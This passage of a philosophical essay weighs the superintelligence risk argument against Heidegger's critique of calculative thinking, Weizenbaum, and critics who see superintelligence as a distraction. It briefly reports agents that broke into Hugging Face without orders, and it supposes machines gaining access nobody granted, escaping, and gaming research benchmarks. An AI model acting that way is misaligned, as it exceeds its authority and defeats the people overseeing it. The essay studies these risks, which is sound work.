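Here *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, *Ȧ* is the rate at which it improves, and *C* is what the resulting AI can do. The first term covers how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. The second covers feedback, since better algorithms make the AI more capable and a more capable AI finds improvements faster. In an invented example, the first term is 0.4, and 1% better algorithms make the AI 0.8% more capable. If 1% more capability speeds up the search by 0.5%, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and growth slows down. If it speeds up the search by 0.8%, the total is 1.04 and growth accelerates.

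Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI self-improvement to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the gain since coding agents appeared at roughly 9%, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. By their estimate, self-improvement isn't yet self-sustaining, but they think the effect is getting stronger and don't rule out that it will reach that point soon.

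Their model turns Chollet's bottlenecks into quantities that companies could measure and publish. A shortage of human judgement, data or computing power would weaken the self-improvement loop. AI might also become very good at improving its scores on research tests without improving much at anything else.

### Slower, or spread across many systems

If Landgrebe and Smith were right, there would be no superintelligence, and the ability premise would be false. Bottlenecks support only the much weaker conclusion that superintelligence would take longer. The delay would help builders notice and correct a wrong goal, but slower improvement can still add up to a large gain. If each design is twice as hard as the last, as in the second row of the table, there is no explosion, but after ten years the machine is about a thousand times as fast as the first.

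Superhuman ability may instead come from many systems working within human institutions. Chollet expects civilisation to produce it, and Kelly expects hundreds of kinds of "extra-human" minds, none of them better than us at everything. Boaz Barak expects scientific progress to keep accelerating because people use its results to build better tools. He doesn't think it helps to picture those tools as a new species, though he sees a real chance that people will create a technology that destroys humanity.

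Yudkowsky thinks it matters little whether there is one agent or a hundred, as long as they pursue a goal coherently together. That condition is demanding, because systems with different owners and tasks might obstruct one another. Even Bostrom accepts that a machine can have less reason to acquire more power when its rivals are about as powerful. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were separate systems, and hundreds of them cooperated well enough to break in.

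Institutions can also restrain such systems. At Anthropic, for example, human reviewers check Claude's code before the company uses it. But these reviewers are the bottleneck in its research, so a company that wants to move faster has a reason to let machines review the code too.

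## Heidegger on calculative thinking as a danger in itself

A company that hands code review to machines because people are too slow has compared speeds and costs and picked the better option. Heidegger called this kind of thinking calculative. He had no objection to it in its place, and he expected technology to become ever more powerful, but he feared that people would forget there was any other way to think.

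### Two kinds of thinking

In October 1955 Heidegger gave a speech in Messkirch, his home town in southern Germany, in honour of the local composer Conradin Kreutzer. He warned his listeners that they could hear the story of Kreutzer's life, enjoy it, and not think at all. People today were "in flight from thinking", he said, and would deny it by pointing to how much planning and research was going on. Heidegger agreed that planners and researchers think, and that nobody can do without them. But a planner takes some conditions as given and works out how to use them for a particular purpose. Heidegger called this calculation "even if it neither works with numbers nor uses an adding machine".

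Heidegger's term "calculative thinking" therefore covers much more than the rote operations of a supermarket till. A general planning a campaign understands what his plans are about, but he is still calculating in Heidegger's sense. This sense is close to Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence as skill at finding means to ends. A superintelligence would be extremely good at calculative thinking, and nothing in the speech implies that building one is impossible.

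The other kind, meditative thinking, "contemplates the meaning which reigns in everything that is". Heidegger says anyone can do it by dwelling on what is close at hand. Suppose a town council is deciding whether to close its library. The treasurer divides the running costs by the number of loans and finds that each loan costs £9, against £2 for an e-book. Another councillor asks why the council measures a library in loans, and what the retired men who spend their mornings there with the newspapers would lose. She may not have an answer by the vote. Heidegger concedes that such thinking looks useless for practical affairs, and says it has to wait, as a farmer waits for seed to come up.

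Heidegger recommended using machines while remaining free to let go of them, an attitude he called releasement (*Gelassenheit*), a word with a long history among German mystics. A council, for example, can look up the cost of a loan without basing its decision on that figure alone. The advice is modest given how sweeping his diagnosis is, but a person could follow it.

Heidegger said that once people had removed the risk of nuclear war, they would face a far greater danger, because calculative thinking might then become the only kind of thinking anyone accepted. He assumed that engineers would tame atomic energy, so the danger he had in mind grows when technology works. Someone who accepts the superintelligence argument would be relieved by a machine that did exactly what people asked. For Heidegger, that machine could be the worst case, since its owners would rarely have a reason to think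 about anything except what to ask for next.

It is hard to agree with Heidegger that this is worse than annihilation. In the same speech, he says that thoughtless people keep their capacity to think and only let it lie fallow. Their grandchildren could therefore start to think, whereas annihilation would leave no grandchildren. He also says that humanity might throw away its meditative nature, but he gives no reason to expect that the loss would be permanent.

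### The Rhine as a supply of power

In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), Heidegger accepts the common view that technology is a means to human ends, but argues that it is more fundamentally a way of "revealing", meaning a way that things show up for people as what they are. For example, a hydroelectric plant turns the Rhine into a supplier of water pressure, whereas an old wooden bridge joined its banks and left it a river. Even as part of the landscape, Heidegger says, the Rhine is now there for inspection by tour groups, on the orders of the holiday industry.

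He calls things that show up in this way standing-reserve, or stock kept ready for further use. An airliner on the runway is stock because every part of it has to be ready to provide transport on demand. People can become stock too, and Heidegger cites talk of "human resources" and of a clinic's "supply of patients". He also describes a forester who walks the same path his grandfather did but now works for the paper industry, whose magazines supply the public with opinions. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) adds the example of a holiday we take to "recharge our batteries" so that we are more productive afterwards.

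Heidegger calls this whole way of revealing enframing (*Gestell*, an ordinary German word for a rack or frame). He insists that enframing is "nothing technological". Scrapping every computer wouldn't end it, and someone who had never touched a computer could still see a forest as so many tonnes of pulp. This is why he says the threat doesn't come primarily from lethal machines. In *The Turning*, Heidegger (1962) adds that the danger stays hidden because technology still looks like a tool in our hands.

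Nearly all of this is about people. Only one remark might seem to limit what machines can do. Hegel defined a machine as an autonomous tool, and Heidegger answers that a machine that counts as stock is "completely unautonomous", because it has its place only through someone's ordering. But this describes the machine's role for the people who order it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were stock in this sense, on call for a test, yet they did something nobody had ordered.

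Heidegger's account is shaky as history. He says that a windmill differs from a power station because it doesn't store the energy of the wind. But medieval millers stored energy too, by damming streams and releasing the water when they had grain to grind. The Roman writer Varro classed slaves as farm equipment that can speak, so treating people as stock is at least two thousand years old. A defender of Heidegger could reply that Varro saw only some things as stock, while modern people are coming to see everything that way. That may be true, but it is a claim about how far an old habit has spread, and it needs evidence from particular times and places.

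The account also makes it hard to tell a small harm from an enormous one. In a 1949 version of the lecture, Heidegger, who had joined the Nazi party in 1933, said that mechanised farming was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. In the published text he kept only the remark that agriculture is now a mechanised food industry. One can find something that a tractor and a gas chamber have in common, but only by overlooking the murders. This is a reason not to rely on Heidegger to decide which of two dangers is worse, though he could still be right that both exist.

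### AI as the latest case

Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, applies this account to current technology, placing AI in a series that begins with nuclear weapons and continues with gene editing. He describes neural networks and driverless taxis without disputing that they work. He asks how technology is changing the people who live with it and what they can do about that.

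Thomson starts from a 1951 lecture in which Heidegger told his students that the most thought-provoking thing about their time was that "we are still not thinking". Thomson points out that the German word for "thought-provoking" ordinarily means something more like "worrying" or "alarming". So the developments that alarm people also give them something to think about, but they will notice this only if they step back, at least briefly, from the demand to act immediately.

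That demand is strong in the debate about superintelligence, where many people believe there is little time left. If they are right, stepping back has a drawback. Thomson's own account of the Cold War suggests as much, since fear of death was useful there. He says that realising the arms race could end in extinction helped push countries towards a simple solution, which was never to use the weapons. He finds no comparable agreement about gene editing or AI. The same solution would also be difficult to apply to AI, because a language model earns its owner nothing until somebody runs it, whereas a missile can deter an enemy without being launched.

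Thomson also uses Heidegger's distinction between fear, which has an object, and anxiety, which doesn't. A hiker fears an approaching bear. An anxious person has stopped feeling at home in the world and can't say what is wrong. Some unease about AI is probably of this second kind, and might remain if every system turned out to be harmless. But the superintelligence argument is about a specific danger, a very able machine with the wrong goal, and that danger may be real even if the people who worry about it are also anxious.

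Rautenberg traces the problem back further, to antiquity. He describes the rush to develop AI as a race to make world and mind calculable, the newest form of an ancient drive towards mathematics and control. He draws first on Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, who argued in the 1930s that Galileo and his successors had replaced the world people experience with a mathematical one. In time people came to regard a bath's temperature of 39 degrees, for example, as the reality and the warmth they felt as a mere effect on the bather. On this view AI continues the replacement by turning sentences, faces and friendships into lists of numbers. Rautenberg takes from Heidegger the claim that people end up as stock for others to compute and exploit.

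We can represent something in numbers without supposing that it is nothing more, as a doctor does when she writes down a patient's temperature. So mathematics alone doesn't explain why a warehouse would rate its workers only by the items they pick per hour. Rautenberg seems to recognise this, because he says Husserl and Heidegger aren't enough and turns to Herbert Marcuse, a student of Heidegger's who became a Marxist. Marcuse connected calculative reason to the way capitalist firms produce things. According to *The origin of one-dimensionality* (Lotz, 2026), Marcuse turned Heidegger's analysis of technology into a concept of social domination.

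The change makes a practical difference. In his 1955 speech Heidegger said that no group of statesmen, scientists or business leaders could "brake or direct the progress of history in the atomic age". Yet German politicians decided to end nuclear power, and the country's last nuclear power stations closed in 2023. Heidegger could reply that Germany's way of seeing nature hadn't changed, since it kept drawing energy from other sources. He may be right about that, but the political decision still shut down the reactors. Rautenberg calls for a political response to AI, which makes sense only if politics can have such effects.

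Neither Thomson nor Rautenberg gives a reason to think that the race will fail. *The Ethical Significance of Gelassenheit in Martin Heidegger* (2026), which is typical of recent work in this respect, accepts that biased and opaque AI systems are a problem, but locates the danger in people's own dealings with the world becoming narrowly calculative and predictive.

### Tasks that computers ought not to have

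Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to a similar worry from within computing. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. If a user mentioned her mother, the program might ask her to say more about her family. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him write the program, tried it and soon asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists thought that programs like it could one day treat patients by the hundred.

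Weizenbaum was appalled, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they can. McCarthy had asked what a judge knows that we can't tell a computer, and Weizenbaum called the question obscene. He distinguished deciding, which a program can do by following a rule, from choosing, which takes judgement. He also thought that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns, because it hadn't lived a human life. That is a claim about the machine's nature, but his conclusion is about what people should do, so a better computer wouldn't refute it.

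Accepting Weizenbaum's conclusion could lead to harm, however. Suppose a program releases as many prisoners on parole as a human board does, and a third fewer of them commit another crime. If the state rejects the program, some people will be robbed or assaulted who would otherwise have been left alone. The prisoner does get a hearing before people who can change their minds and who have to live with their decision. That has some value, but it isn't obvious that it justifies the additional assaults. Weizenbaum has a better case where taking responsibility is most of the point, as when a president grants a pardon or a parliament declares war.

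People may want to hand over such choices even when the machine is no better at them. *AI and the machinization of humans* (2026), which draws on Weizenbaum, argues that AI now offers relief from the burden of deciding who to be, as religion used to. If so, a machine wouldn't have to seize control, because its owners would keep giving it more to decide.

Weizenbaum's rule would also make a misdirected superintelligence somewhat less dangerous, since a machine without authority over courts, money or weapons would have to do more before it could cause much damage. The rule wouldn't be enough, because a sufficiently capable machine could gain access that nobody had given it.

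### Whether superintelligence is a distraction

Some critics go further and say that talk about superintelligence draws attention away from what AI is already doing. Suther ends his *New Statesman* article this way, saying that anyone waiting for mechanical overlords has failed to notice that the overlords "have already arrived". He expects companies to use language models to speed up work and cut costs, and quotes Karl Marx's remark that the most developed machinery makes people work longer than they did with the crudest tools. Marx also thought the same machinery could free people, and Suther would like AI to become an extension of human intelligence instead of its competitor. He says this would require us to "pull the emergency brake" on the present economy.

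Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objected to the word "superhuman" in *The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), an essay in the American magazine Noema. Vallor thinks that calling a machine superhuman because it does tasks faster and better than people reduces being human to doing tasks, and so leaves out most of what matters about us. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". That definition excludes sitting up all night with a dying father, which no such system does better than a person.

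Defenders of the risk argument can reply that they use "intelligence" as a technical term for skill. That doesn't fully answer Vallor's worry that people will start using the technical sense in everyday life and judge their children by it.

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, gives the sharpest political version of this argument. In his essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema in December 2025, he accuses technology's "prophets" of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. He thinks the real question is who gets to decide what kinds of intelligence people build, and that the public should have that right.

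O'Sullivan is right to be suspicious of a company that builds a dangerous thing and offers protection from it. But a danger can be real even if someone profits from fear of it, as locksmiths profit from fear of burglars. The argument is also only that machines *can* come to far exceed us, not that they inevitably will. Some of the people who believe this most firmly want governments to ban attempts to build such machines.

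In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho makes a related complaint without dismissing the technology. He writes that fears of malicious superintelligence have "overshadowed" the political and economic risks, and he examines an unlikely but extreme case in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy in very few hands and breaks democratic institutions. This could happen only if machines could do most of what people do, so he can't treat the ability premise as a fantasy.

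In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether one worry crowds out another. They showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three survey experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more in any case. This is good evidence against the charge of distraction as a claim about public opinion, but little evidence about legislators or research funders, who have limited time and money and may have to choose.

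### Whether the risk argument has the same fault

A Heideggerian can also turn the criticism on the risk argument itself. The argument pictures a mind as something that optimises, and some of its best-known defenders weigh futures by expected value. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposes that the Earth's future could contain at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives. If somebody then reduces the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 10<sup>−8</sup>, the expected gain in lives is

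$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8}$$

or a hundred million. By this reckoning a tiny reduction in the risk is worth more than certainly saving ten million children. Future people enter the sum only as a quantity, and any present good has a price in terms of them. Heidegger would have had no difficulty in recognising this as calculative thinking.

The objection to the calculation is serious, but the calculation is an argument about how much effort to spend, and it isn't one of the four premises. A woman who thought a machine had a one in ten chance of killing her children wouldn't need the calculation to become alarmed.

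The premises do describe a mind as an optimiser, but they don't recommend being one. An epidemiologist can likewise model a virus as a thing that copies itself without admiring it or thinking that people should live like that. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser illustrates well what Heidegger feared. He described modern technology as "driving on to the maximum yield at the minimum expense", and the machine does nothing else. It treats the Earth as a supply of metal, and it would treat people as stock too. Yudkowsky once wrote that such a machine would neither love nor hate you, but that you are made of atoms it could use for something else.

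The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang drew a less flattering conclusion from the resemblance. In a 2017 BuzzFeed essay, he discussed Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang observed that this AI behaves like technology companies, which pursue growth without considering whether it is a good idea. He thought executives imagined a superintelligence like this because they couldn't imagine any other kind.

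Chiang may be right about the executives, but the shared-means premise rests on how a machine that ranks its actions by a goal would behave, not on what the executives imagine. The picture of an optimiser could still mislead people about language models, which contain no explicit ranking of that kind. Finding out whether it does requires studying the models, and Heidegger's criticism of human thinking doesn't help with that.

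### Premises and priorities

Heidegger's criticism doesn't refute any of the four premises, and it makes two of them more plausible. Calculative thinking, as he describes it, takes its purposes as given, so it can serve nearly any purpose. The independence premise is roughly the same claim about high ability.

If Heidegger is right, the misdirection premise becomes more plausible. Builders have to turn what they want into something a machine can optimise or a training process can score. If they have lost the habit of asking what a thing is for, they will tend to choose whatever is easy to count. The treasurer would have told the machine to maximise loans per pound, and it would have closed the library. His colleague had already noticed the men with the newspapers, whom that objective leaves out. The more people think like the treasurer, the more of what matters to them they will leave out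 of the goals they give machines, and the less likely they are to notice the omission.

This gives people who worry about superintelligence their own reason to take Heidegger seriously. But meditative thinking isn't enough for them, because somebody also has to find the fault in the training process and estimate how likely a system is to escape. Heidegger said that both calculative and meditative thinking are necessary.

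His argument has more force as a criticism of priorities, because the two dangers don't always call for the same measures. Keeping people in charge of pardons and wars helps with both, and so does slowing down when a company can't explain why it wants a system. But research that makes machines reliably obedient reduces only the danger from misdirected ones. If that research succeeds completely, the council can ask a trustworthy machine what to do about the library. The machine's answer may well mention the men with the newspapers, and the councillors may adopt its recommendation without any of them thinking about the matter.
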